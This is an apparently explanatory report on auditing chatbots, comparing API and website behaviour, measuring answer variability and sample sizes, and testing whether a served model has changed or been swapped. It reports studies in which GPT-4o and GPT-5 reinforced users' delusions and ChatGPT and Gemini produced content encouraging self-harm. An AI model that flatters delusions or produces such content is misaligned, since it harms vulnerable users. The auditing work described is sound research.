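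The gap also changed during the conversations. From the start, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than on the website, but the website reached similar levels after about 15 turns. An auditor who stopped after five turns would have reported a larger gap than one who continued to twenty. The simulated user may add to such differences, because it reacts to each reply, and a small early difference can make two conversations diverge.

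### Sensitive and harmful requests

Companies may also apply stricter content rules on their websites than in their APIs. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2025 with 100 questions and statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects. They sent each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once on the website, where they had to enter the text by hand. They conclude that the websites consistently moderate more, for example by adding warnings or leaving out information.

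Their own results don't support such a firm conclusion. Evaluators decided which answer in each pair showed more moderation, if either did. Two human annotators working together chose the website over the API by 6 to 4 for Gemini and 3 to 1 for ChatGPT. GPT-4o, one of two LLM judges, chose the website by 18 to 9 for Gemini and 18 to 13 for ChatGPT. Splits this uneven could arise by chance. Only the other judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, found a clear difference, choosing the website by 42 to 6 for Gemini and 78 to 5 for ChatGPT.

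Lipphardt and colleagues also used a classifier, a smaller model trained to label individual answers as moderated or not. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, but only 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, it labelled 78% of website answers and 89% of API answers as moderated. Both services had more answers labelled as moderated where their answers were longer, which was on the website for ChatGPT and through the API for Gemini. The labels may partly reflect length, since a longer answer has more room for warnings.

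Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. First, the researchers collected only one answer per prompt from the API and one from the website, so they can't separate differences between the two from the ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt. A second run through the API would have shown how often moderation differs between two API answers. Second, they told the model to act as an expert at responding to statements, but put this instruction in the system prompt on the API and in the user's message on the website, where the company's own system prompt presumably came before it. Models may treat the same words differently in the two positions. Putting the instruction in the user's message in both cases would have avoided this problem.

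*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a Canadian audit, found a larger difference for ChatGPT. It tested whether four chatbots would produce harmful content, such as content that encourages self-harm. The tests covered six of the seven categories of harm in Bill C-34, which was introduced in June 2026 and would regulate chatbots offered to the public. The audit ran 420 conversations in English and French. ChatGPT produced the harmful content in 62% of conversations through the API and 38% on the website. Gemini produced it in 62% through the API and 67% on the website. Claude refused almost every time through both.

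Each system had at most 60 conversations, so Gemini's 5-point difference amounts to about three conversations and may be due to chance. ChatGPT's 24-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, whereas the website mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues say they can't tell whether the website's safeguards or its choice of model caused the difference. They also reached the APIs through OpenRouter, so their results have the same uncertainty as those of Kirgis and colleagues.

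A regulator can use the 38% to judge how well ChatGPT protects its users, whatever the cause, as long as the test conversations resemble the risk in question. But the regulator can't tell from the difference between 62% and 38% whether OpenAI's added safeguards work.

### Cited sources

The gap may be largest in the sources that chatbots cite. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 requests for product recommendations that real people had written to chatbots. They sent each request three times to ChatGPT and Gemini, both on the websites without logging in and through the APIs with web search available. Their program sent each request to the API as soon as the website finished answering, usually within a fifth of a second, so a change in search results between the two requests is unlikely to explain any difference.

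The researchers then compared the domains, such as reddit.com, that each pair of answers cited. They divided the number of domains cited in both answers by the number cited in at least one. The average overlap was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. At 12%, two answers that each cite nine domains would have about two in common.

Repeated requests to the same website can return different sources, which would explain some of this difference. But the websites and the APIs also displayed different kinds of sources, so an audit of commercial bias that used only an API might misjudge which kinds ordinary users see.

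One weakness of this comparison is that ChatGPT's website did not show which model answered people who had not logged in. When the researchers asked the chatbot, it named the model they were using in the API, but they could not verify this. The API and the website also report sources differently. ChatGPT's API, for instance, lists both the pages that the search returned and those that the answer cites, while the website shows citations for the answer as a whole. An auditor has to decide which list to compare, or the result may reflect only these differences in reporting.

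*AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers*, a news item summarising a study by Anthony Lee, reports that Lee sent 120 product questions to several chatbots. In a browser, Google's AI Mode cited Reddit for 44% of the questions, Perplexity for 20% and ChatGPT for 17%, while Claude never cited it. Through the APIs, none of them cited Reddit. The summary does not give the dates, model versions or search settings. The absence of Reddit citations could be due to different source rules, API requests sent without web search, or a program that misread the citations. The result is a reason to test Reddit citations in both browsers and APIs, but it is not solid evidence that APIs never cite Reddit.

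Any result about Reddit also depends on the date. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks what chatbots cite. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August 2026 and had dropped to 0.52% by mid-August. An auditor who tested the website in July and the API in late August could have mistaken this drop for a difference between the website and the API.

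### Is a fixed correction possible?

In Wang and colleagues' results, subtracting a fixed number of points from the API score does little to improve it as an estimate of the website score. Across 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the two scores differed by 3.7 points on average. Subtracting 3.4 points from every API score reduces the average error only to 3.4 points and makes the estimate worse in 28 combinations.

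GPT 5.3 Instant on BBQ, one of those 28, scored 91.5% through the API and 93.9% on the website. The correction would lower the estimate to 88.1%, increasing the error from 2.4 to 5.8 percentage points. For Claude Haiku on AITA, the same correction is far too small. It would lower the estimate from 72.6% to 69.2%, but the website's score was 44.2%.

A separate correction for each benchmark would work better, reducing the average error to about 2.4 points. But auditors can calculate it only after they have tested the websites, and by then they already have the result they wanted. The correction may also not carry over to a new model or a later month. The gaps for a single benchmark varied widely between systems, even within one company, and GPT-4o's gap changed in the course of a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed within two months.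 For cited sources, no correction is possible, because subtracting points from a score doesn't reveal which domains the website would have cited.

Auditors can measure the gap for their own questions. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 questions about medicines to an API and, at the same time, puts a random 100 of them to the website. Of the API's 1,000 answers, 92% contain the necessary warning. In the sample of 100, only the API gives the warning in 12 cases, and only the website does in 4. The website is 8 percentage points worse on this sample, so the best estimate for the product is 84%.

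The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from almost 0 to about 16 points, so the product's true rate could be close to the API's or far below it. With 400 questions on the website and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 12 points. The result would apply only to the account type, settings and dates of the test. Still, the test would need less than half as many website requests as a full audit, and readers could see how much uncertainty comes from using API results to estimate what the product does.

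### Products without an API

Some products, such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, have no API. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Harvey and colleagues (2025) compared Rufus's answers with those of their own version, which they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini through the API.

A rebuilt copy is useful for experiments because the auditor knows its instructions and can change one at a time, send thousands of questions and repeat them later. If the copy also gives worse answers to questions in a minoritised dialect, the problem can arise in this kind of chatbot without anything specific to Amazon, so auditors would have reason to look for it in other shopping assistants.

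The copy can't show how often the problem occurs in Rufus, because its model, instructions and product data may all differ from Amazon's. Wang and colleagues failed to reproduce the websites' behavior even with the companies' own models and published versions of the system prompts, so someone who rebuilds a product without these should expect to do no better. If the copy and the real product gave similar answers to a set of test questions, that would support using the copy for questions of that kind, but an auditor would have to check again after every update of the real product.

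### When an API audit is the right choice

The API is the right place to test when the people affected use products built on it, as many companies' customers do. If a pharmacy uses an API for its own chatbot, an audit of ChatGPT's website would miss the pharmacy's instructions and might test another model. Ideally, the auditor would test the pharmacy's finished chatbot, but an audit of the API can show what the pharmacy has to work with. Steel and colleagues make a similar point about safety: companion chatbots and other outside products start with whatever protection the API provides, so the 62% for ChatGPT's API matters to their users even though ChatGPT's own users had more protection.

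An API is also better for testing cause and effect. Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search and showed how much the models' accuracy on recent news depended on it, which is hard to do on a website that triggers searches automatically. The tests with and without search both use the API, so differences between the API and the website do not bias the comparison, though the size of the effect may still differ on the website.

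Finally, an auditor can use the API to search for problems and the website to confirm them. With thousands of cheap requests, the auditor can find the few drugs for which a chatbot often omits a warning, and then ask the website about those drugs repeatedly. This saves time but misses any problem that occurs only on the website. In the AITA test, for instance, a search through Claude Haiku's API would have overlooked many of the pairs in which the website sided with the poster both times. The auditor should therefore put to the website a random sample of the questions that the API search did not flag.

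## How much do answers vary between identical requests, and how many repeats are enough?

A chatbot can answer the same question differently a minute later, even if the company has changed nothing. An auditor who asks the warfarin question once and gets no warning about bleeding can't tell whether the omission is typical or rare. Single answers are also a weak basis for comparing services, because answers from two services may differ no more than two answers from the same service would. The number of repeats an auditor needs depends on how much the answers vary and on whether the audit concerns one question, a whole subject or a difference between services.

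### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the first word of an answer has a 60% chance of being "yes" and a 40% chance of being "no", about four answers in ten will begin with "no", and the rest of each answer will usually agree with its first word.

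Two API settings limit this randomness. The temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. The seed is a number that starts the random-number generator, so requests with the same seed get the same sequence of random numbers. Temperature zero or a fixed seed would make the answers identical if the token probabilities stayed the same, but the probabilities change slightly from one request to the next, so the answers can still differ.

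*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces these changes mainly to the load on the server. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order varies because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add. An auditor's request may therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after it may change as well.

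Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant calculations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

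This fix slows processing. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running models has begun to include batch-invariant calculations, but an outside auditor can't see whether a particular company uses them.

Other hardware and software choices also affect how much answers vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two common number formats on four models and five benchmarks. The probabilities were roughly five to eleven times less stable in BF16, which keeps fewer significant digits, than in FP16. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise significantly affects tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly affects those near 0 or 1. Auditors should therefore expect the most variation on questions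 where no single answer is highly probable.

A seed does not solve this problem, because it fixes only the random picks, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of answers requested from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds diverged at a small number of positions. Even one divergence near the start of an answer can change most of what follows.

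Live web search adds more variation because the model also reads the pages the chatbot finds. The chatbot may search in one run and not in the next, or word its search differently. Even the same search can return different pages. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) found that Google's data centres could give different results for the same query, probably because their copies of the search index did not match.

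Companies also run A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a different version of a product. If a company randomly assigns a version for each request, the test adds to the variation between repeats. If it assigns one to each account, all the repeats from an auditor's account may agree and still differ from what most users get. More repeats from that account would not reveal the problem.

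### Should an auditor set the temperature to zero?

Setting the temperature to zero makes less difference than many people expect. In spring 2026, Wang and colleagues varied the randomness settings of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose APIs all still accepted a temperature with reasoning turned off. At temperature zero, two runs received the same score on 97.8% to 100% of the questions, and only one of the eight combinations of model and benchmark reached 100%. At a temperature of 0.7, the range was 96.9% to 98.7%.

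Support for temperature and seeds differs between models and can change with a new release, so auditors need to check the documentation for the exact model they are testing. They should also record any setting that the API rejected or ignored.

Lowering the temperature also changes what the auditor measures. Suppose a model must answer with a single word, and the correct word has a probability of 70%. The model is right seven times out of ten at the normal temperature, but every time at temperature zero. An auditor who tested at temperature zero would report a perfect score for a product that gives three in ten users the wrong answer.

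Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly varies from question to question, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to zero turns each chance into either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. Repeating the requests can't reduce this variance. An auditor who wants to know what users get should keep the product's normal settings and repeat the requests.

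### What an agreement rate means

An auditor who runs every question at least twice can measure the variation directly. If a chatbot passes a question with probability p, two independent runs both pass with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)². The probability that the two scores agree is therefore:

p² + (1 − p)²

If the chatbot passes a question 90% of the time, two runs agree 82% of the time: both pass in 81% of cases and both fail in 1%. Agreement is lowest, at 50%, when the chatbot passes a question half the time.

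The formula also lets us estimate p from a measured agreement rate. The lowest agreement that Wang and colleagues recorded was 77.5%, for GPT 5.4 Thinking on the website version of WinoGrande. Setting the formula equal to 0.775 gives a p of about 0.87 or 0.13, so if all the questions behave alike, each one gets its less common score in about 13% of runs.

But scores rarely vary by the same amount on every question. The chatbot might get the same score every time on 55% of the questions and score at random on the other 45%. Agreement would again be 77.5%, but the less common score would appear in 22.5% of runs. These are the two extremes, so the true average lies between 13% and 22.5%. The calculation also assumes independent runs, so the suspected fault in some of these runs may account for part of the disagreement.

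With more than two possible answers, the probability that two runs agree is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. If three phones come first in 50%, 30% and 20% of a chatbot's recommendations, the same phone comes first in two runs 38% of the time.

### How much do commercial chatbots vary?

A pass-or-fail score hides much of the variation between repeats, because two very different answers can both pass. Studies that compare the brands, products or sources named in the answers find much less agreement.

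Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports on a test by the market research firm SparkToro, in which hundreds of volunteers ran prompts 2,961 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. For ChatGPT and Google, the chance that two runs of a prompt returned the same list of brands was below 1 in 100. The answers are probably less random than this figure suggests, because the volunteers' different accounts and locations may have affected the results. The measure is also strict, since two lists that differ by one brand count as different.

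*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) measured partial overlap instead. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Mode 32 German-language questions about consumer topics, up to ten times each, and compared only answers given within 24 hours of each other. They calculated overlap as in the comparison of API and website sources. Depending on the topic, the average was 32% to 43% for cited sources and 33% to 48% for brands. The brand figures exclude real estate, which had too few brand mentions.

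Sources overlapped least for ChatGPT, at 23%, and most for Gemini, at 51%. These averages leave out answers without citations, and only 42.2% of ChatGPT's runs had citations. To measure how often readers see a particular source, an auditor would have to include the runs without citations. Schulte and colleagues also found that sources from consecutive days overlapped by 34% to 42%, about as much as sources from the same day. An auditor who checked once a day could easily mistake this ordinary variation for a change in the service.

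The most detailed measurements come from *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026). They chose 200 questions that call for a list, such as a request for board games, and sent each one 50 times to each of the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, without logging in. They did this for both Germany and the United States, making 60,000 requests over four days in July 2026. The table shows how well two answers to the same question agreed, and how often the first item changed at least once in the 50 runs.

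| Service | Two answers name the same item first | Average overlap of the items | First item changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini | 66% | 60% | 74% |
| Perplexity | 66% | 57% | 81% |

The first item can change even when the rest of the list doesn't. When two answers named different items first, both items appeared somewhere in both lists about 40% of the time. An auditor therefore needs to report how often a product appears and how often it comes first as separate figures.

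Web search explains only part of this variation. Even when two ChatGPT answers used the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists had an average similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same items in the same order. The time between two runs made no difference, so a change in the services during those four days is an unlikely explanation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could not separate the remaining causes, such as random sampling, product experiments and the commercial service that delivered their requests.

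How much answers varied depended mostly on the question. Differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variance in stability, while topic, service and country together accounted for less than 5%. Questions the researchers wrote themselves got more stable answers than those from existing collections, some of which came from real chats. An auditor therefore can't safely reuse the number of repeats from another study, even one on the same subject, and should run a small pilot with the audit's own questions.

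### How many runs does one question need?

If an audit covers a single question, only repeats can make the estimate more precise. Suppose a chatbot gives the bleeding warning in 46 of 50 runs, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. A small number of runs is especially weak evidence that failures are rare. If all five of five runs contain the warning, the chatbot could still omit it up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence. After 50 runs without an omission, that upper limit falls to about 6%.

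The number of runs needed to identify the product that a chatbot most often recommends first depends on how far that product leads the next one. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested whether seven or eight runs, which earlier work had recommended for tracking brands and sources, were enough. Eight runs almost always identified the leader when it was at least 40 percentage points ahead, as it was in about 70% of cases. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified the leader only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

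If one phone comes first in 45% of answers and another in 40%, an auditor needs about 1,300 runs to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 5 percentage points. Reporting both percentages makes more sense than paying for that many runs to establish which phone comes first more often.

Repeating a request on one service also doesn't show how another will answer. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first in every answer, while Perplexity never listed it.

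### More questions or more runs?

Most audits are about a subject, such as advice on medicines, and the questions are only a sample of those people might ask. The result then varies for two reasons: the auditor could have chosen other questions, and the chatbot could have answered the chosen ones differently. Let B be the variance between questions and W the average variance within a question. For n questions with K runs each, the standard error of the average score, which measures its typical chance error, is:

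√((B + W/K) / n)

The variance of the result depends on W, the variance between runs of the same question, and B, the variance between questions. More runs per question reduce only the effect of W, while more questions reduce the effect of both. Miller derives this split and gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so W is twice as large as B. In that example, doubling the number of questions cuts the variance of the result by half. Doubling the runs per question from one to two cuts it by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

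A pilot can estimate both quantities. For pass-or-fail scores, W is half the rate at which two runs disagree, and B + W is the average score times one minus that score. Suppose a chatbot passes 90% of the time and two runs agree 94% of the time. Then W is 0.03, B + W is 0.09, and B is 0.06. The table shows what different designs would achieve.

| Questions | Runs per question | Total requests | Standard error in points |
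|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 |

With 500 requests, asking 500 questions once each gives half the standard error of asking 100 questions five times each. It also gives a lower standard error than asking 100 questions 50 times each, which takes 5,000 requests.

However, a new question costs more than a repeat if an expert has to write it and decide what a good answer must contain. The cheapest design for a given precision runs each question K = √((W/B) × c) times, where c is the cost of preparing a question divided by the cost of one run. In the example, W/B is one half, so the best number of runs per question is two if preparing a question costs as much as eight runs, and rises to five only if it costs as much as 50.

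Repeats are worth more in two situations. One is an audit of a fixed list, such as 50 questions a regulator has specified. No other questions matter, so B drops out of the formula, leaving only the variation among answers to the same question.

The other is a comparison in which two services answer the same questions. Here B measures how much the difference between the services varies from question to question, and it is often small because the same questions are hard for both. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on many benchmarks and found that variation within questions was usually larger than variation between them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two models that each solve about half the tasks must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison with one run per task. Pairing the tasks or averaging many runs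 lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In such comparisons, repeats can help almost as much as new questions and cost less.

### A sample-size example

Suppose an auditor expects a chatbot to pass 90% of questions through the API and 86.6% on the website. This gap of 3.4 points is the average that Wang and colleagues found. The auditor wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. With independent sets of questions on the two sides, each side needs:

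(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.866 × 0.134) / 0.034² ≈ 1,400 questions

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The required number of questions grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many.

Asking the API and the website the same questions usually reduces the number needed. If only the API passes 6.7% of the questions, only the website passes 3.3%, and they score the same on the other 90%, the auditor needs about 670 questions. The reduction would be smaller if the two agreed less often. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does the calculation for independent questions and can also simulate the case where a question's difficulty affects both the API's and the website's results.

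An auditor who needs 1,400 different questions can't substitute 280 questions asked five times each. In the earlier example, where W was 0.03 and B was 0.06, those 1,400 answers would give about as precise an estimate as 380 different questions asked once each.

### Answers that are not independent

Answers that share a question, passage, template or account tend to be right or wrong together. Treating them as independent, for example by counting repeats as separate questions, therefore overstates how much information they contain. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages.

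Templates have the same effect. An auditor might write "Can I take ibuprofen while I am on warfarin?" and then replace ibuprofen with 99 other drugs, which gives 100 questions that all share one wording. If that tidy wording makes the chatbot more likely to mention interactions, it may do well on all 100 and still miss the warning when a patient types "took an advil, on blood thinners, ok??". The standard error would account for the choice of drugs but not the choice of wording.

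The auditor should use several templates and keep related answers together in the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases, estimating uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. The paper also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

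Accounts can affect scores even when they look alike. Suppose three accounts each ask 200 different questions, and 1% of the variance in the scores comes from differences between accounts. The variance of the average is about 3 times (1 + 199 × 0.01) what it would be if the answers were independent, so the 600 answers give only about as much precision as 200 independent ones. Three accounts are also too few to estimate that 1% reliably. Using more accounts with fewer questions each would help. When comparing two models or two wordings, testing both on every account largely cancels out the differences between accounts.

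### Twin accounts

Rotating accounts does not work when the audit is about the accounts, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot treats older users differently. Auditors of search engines solved this with twin accounts, which are set up identically and do the same things at the same time. Any difference between the twins is noise, and a claimed effect has to be larger than that noise.

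Hannak and colleagues used this control to measure how much Google personalised its search results. They recruited 200 people with Google accounts to run 80 searches each. Whenever a participant searched, two scripts sent the same query from fresh accounts. The participants' results differed from the scripts' results 11.7 percentage points more often than the scripts' results differed from each other. Without the second script, the researchers would have counted the noise as personalisation too.

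They then tested possible causes with invented users. For gender, they created one male account, one account marked "other" and two identical female accounts. All four ran the same 120 searches every day for a week. Results differed no more between genders than between the two female accounts, so they found no sign of personalisation by gender. Location had an effect beyond the noise, typically changing about one result on the page.

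The twins worked because the researchers also controlled other sources of noise. The scripts ran all the accounts' searches at the same moment and sent them to the same Google address. They also waited 11 minutes between searches, because an earlier search could affect the next one. For example, searching for Hawaii and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters brought up results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii.

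A similar baseline is useful when auditors compare chatbots without using accounts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's product recommendations overlapped by only 17.8% on average between repeats of the same request, compared with 28.7% for Gemini. ChatGPT's overlap with Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results, was not significantly different from the overlap between its own repeats. A difference between one ChatGPT answer and one AI Overview would therefore not be evidence that the two services favour different products.

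To test whether a service treats users differently by age, an auditor could give two accounts the profile of a 75-year-old and a third the profile of a 25-year-old, then ask all three the same 200 questions about medicines. Suppose the older and younger accounts get different scores on 14% of the questions, and the two older accounts differ on 12%. Only 2 percentage points, or four questions, could then be due to age, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

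One pair of twin accounts is not enough if the chatbot's company runs experiments on accounts. If the company splits accounts equally between two versions, the twins will get the same version about half the time, which will make the noise look smaller than it is. A better design would use perhaps ten accounts for each age, with the profiles assigned at random. The auditor could then check whether the age groups differ by more than the variation among accounts of the same age would produce by chance.

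## Can an auditor tell which model answered, and whether it has changed?

An auditor with API access can often detect that a model has changed, and can sometimes identify a cheap substitute. On a chatbot's website, the same tests reveal much less. Three separate problems make a model's name unreliable:

- An alias is a model name that the company can point to a newer version at any time, so the same name may mean different models in May and June.
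- A router is software that chooses among several models for each request, so two questions sent a minute apart may get answers from different models.
- A reseller sells access to other companies' models, and may serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

Providers often document their aliases and routers, while a reseller that swaps models misleads its customers. In all three cases, the auditor may attribute one model's answers to another.

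### Snapshots and aliases

Many API model names include a date. For example, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to a snapshot, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and the date signals that the company will keep serving that version. An alias such as "gpt-5-chat-latest" has no date. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, this alias "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT".

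An auditor who tests a snapshot can report that 92% of the answers about warfarin from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o included a warning about bleeding, and others can check that figure for as long as OpenAI offers that version. An auditor who tests an alias can report only what the service did on the test dates. An alias is still better for tracking what customers receive over time, because their version changes too.

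Even a snapshot does not guarantee identical service, because the company can keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and still change the servers or software that run it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

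### Two cases of drift

The best-known evidence of drift, a change in a service's behaviour over time, comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The paper tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's March version followed it, with answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version's answers averaged 4 characters and were usually just "no". The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. Since half were prime, it was about as accurate as a program that always answers no. Without the instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0% between the two versions. Most of the drop therefore came from GPT-4 no longer following the instruction,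 and an auditor who had left it out of the prompt would have reported a much smaller drift.

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that were both available at the time, so their results show that the newer version behaved differently from the older one, not that either snapshot changed. But an application that used an undated model name could have moved from the older snapshot to the newer one without any change to its code.

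The more recent case concerns an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis and colleagues, compared API conversations from early October 2025 with the original mid-August results of Spiral-Bench, the benchmark that supplied their opening messages. On the 14 messages common to both, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August. In October, helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar order of magnitude. GPT-4o's behaviour stayed about the same.

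GPT-5 itself graded the conversations for this comparison. The human graders scored helpful behaviour in October only about 2.6 times as high as harmful behaviour, so the size of the reversal depends on the grader. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only 14 conversations at each date and they varied widely, but it is unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

The route to the model changed as well. Spiral-Bench used the companies' own APIs, while the October requests went through the intermediary OpenRouter. GPT-4o's requests changed route in the same way without a similar shift in behaviour, so OpenRouter alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI pointed the alias to a new version. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that behaviour changed even though the version didn't, but testing an alias can't show that the version stayed the same.

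### Comparing two samples of answers

Because answers vary between identical requests, an auditor needs a statistical test to tell a changed model from ordinary variation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that needs only the text of the answers:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. The researchers used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
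2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference. This can be a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, or the same API at an earlier date.
3. Collect the same number from the service under test, with the same settings.
4. Compare every pair of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which they have the same token or character. This count is the pair's similarity, k.
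5. Calculate whether answers resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble answers from the other sample.

With N answers in each sample, p for answers from the reference and q for answers from the service, the test statistic is:

[Σ k(p, p′) + Σ k(q, q′)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(p, q) / N²

The first part measures similarity within each sample, and the second measures similarity between the two samples. Pairs of answers to different prompts count as having zero similarity. If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

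Suppose an auditor asks the reference and the service the same question ten times each, and every answer is "yes" or "no". The reference returns "yes" nine times and the service returns it five times. The answers match in 80% of pairs from the reference, 44% of pairs from the service, and 50% of pairs with one answer from each. The statistic is 0.80 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24.

To judge whether 0.24 is large, the auditor randomly splits the 20 answers into two new groups of ten and recalculates the statistic. Over many such splits, about 14% of the results will be at least 0.24. Chance could easily have produced the difference, so ten answers to a single question are not enough.

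The test is much stronger with 250 answers on each side. Gao and colleagues tried it on models they had watermarked or quantised (stored with fewer digits per weight to cut computing costs). In the median case, it detected the alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test caught every swap except some within the Llama family, where the detection rate could drop to about 75%.

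In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies served Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity's answers were also less varied, which a different randomness setting might explain, so the result does not show that the company had swapped the model.

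An auditor who can run the reference model can also use the rank-based uniformity test. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks the API's answer among them using the reference model's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

### Daily checks for a change

Large comparisons are expensive to repeat every day. One project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Newer methods reduce the cost by requesting only a single token.

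Chauvin and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the model gives two first tokens almost equal probability. They send very short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. These near-ties are a nuisance in an ordinary audit but useful here, because even a small change to the model can break them. The researchers sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline. Each day after that, the auditor sends five prompts three times each and looks for a lasting shift in the mix of answers.

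The researchers tested the method on slightly altered versions of nine small models. It scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog, which showed that the provider Together AI had redirected the name of an older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model, so the name in a user's request no longer identified the model that answered.

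Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which give more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token back. They averaged the logarithm of each candidate token's probability over many requests, then compared the averages from two periods using a permutation test. On altered versions of five small models, this method ranked the changed model above the unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146.

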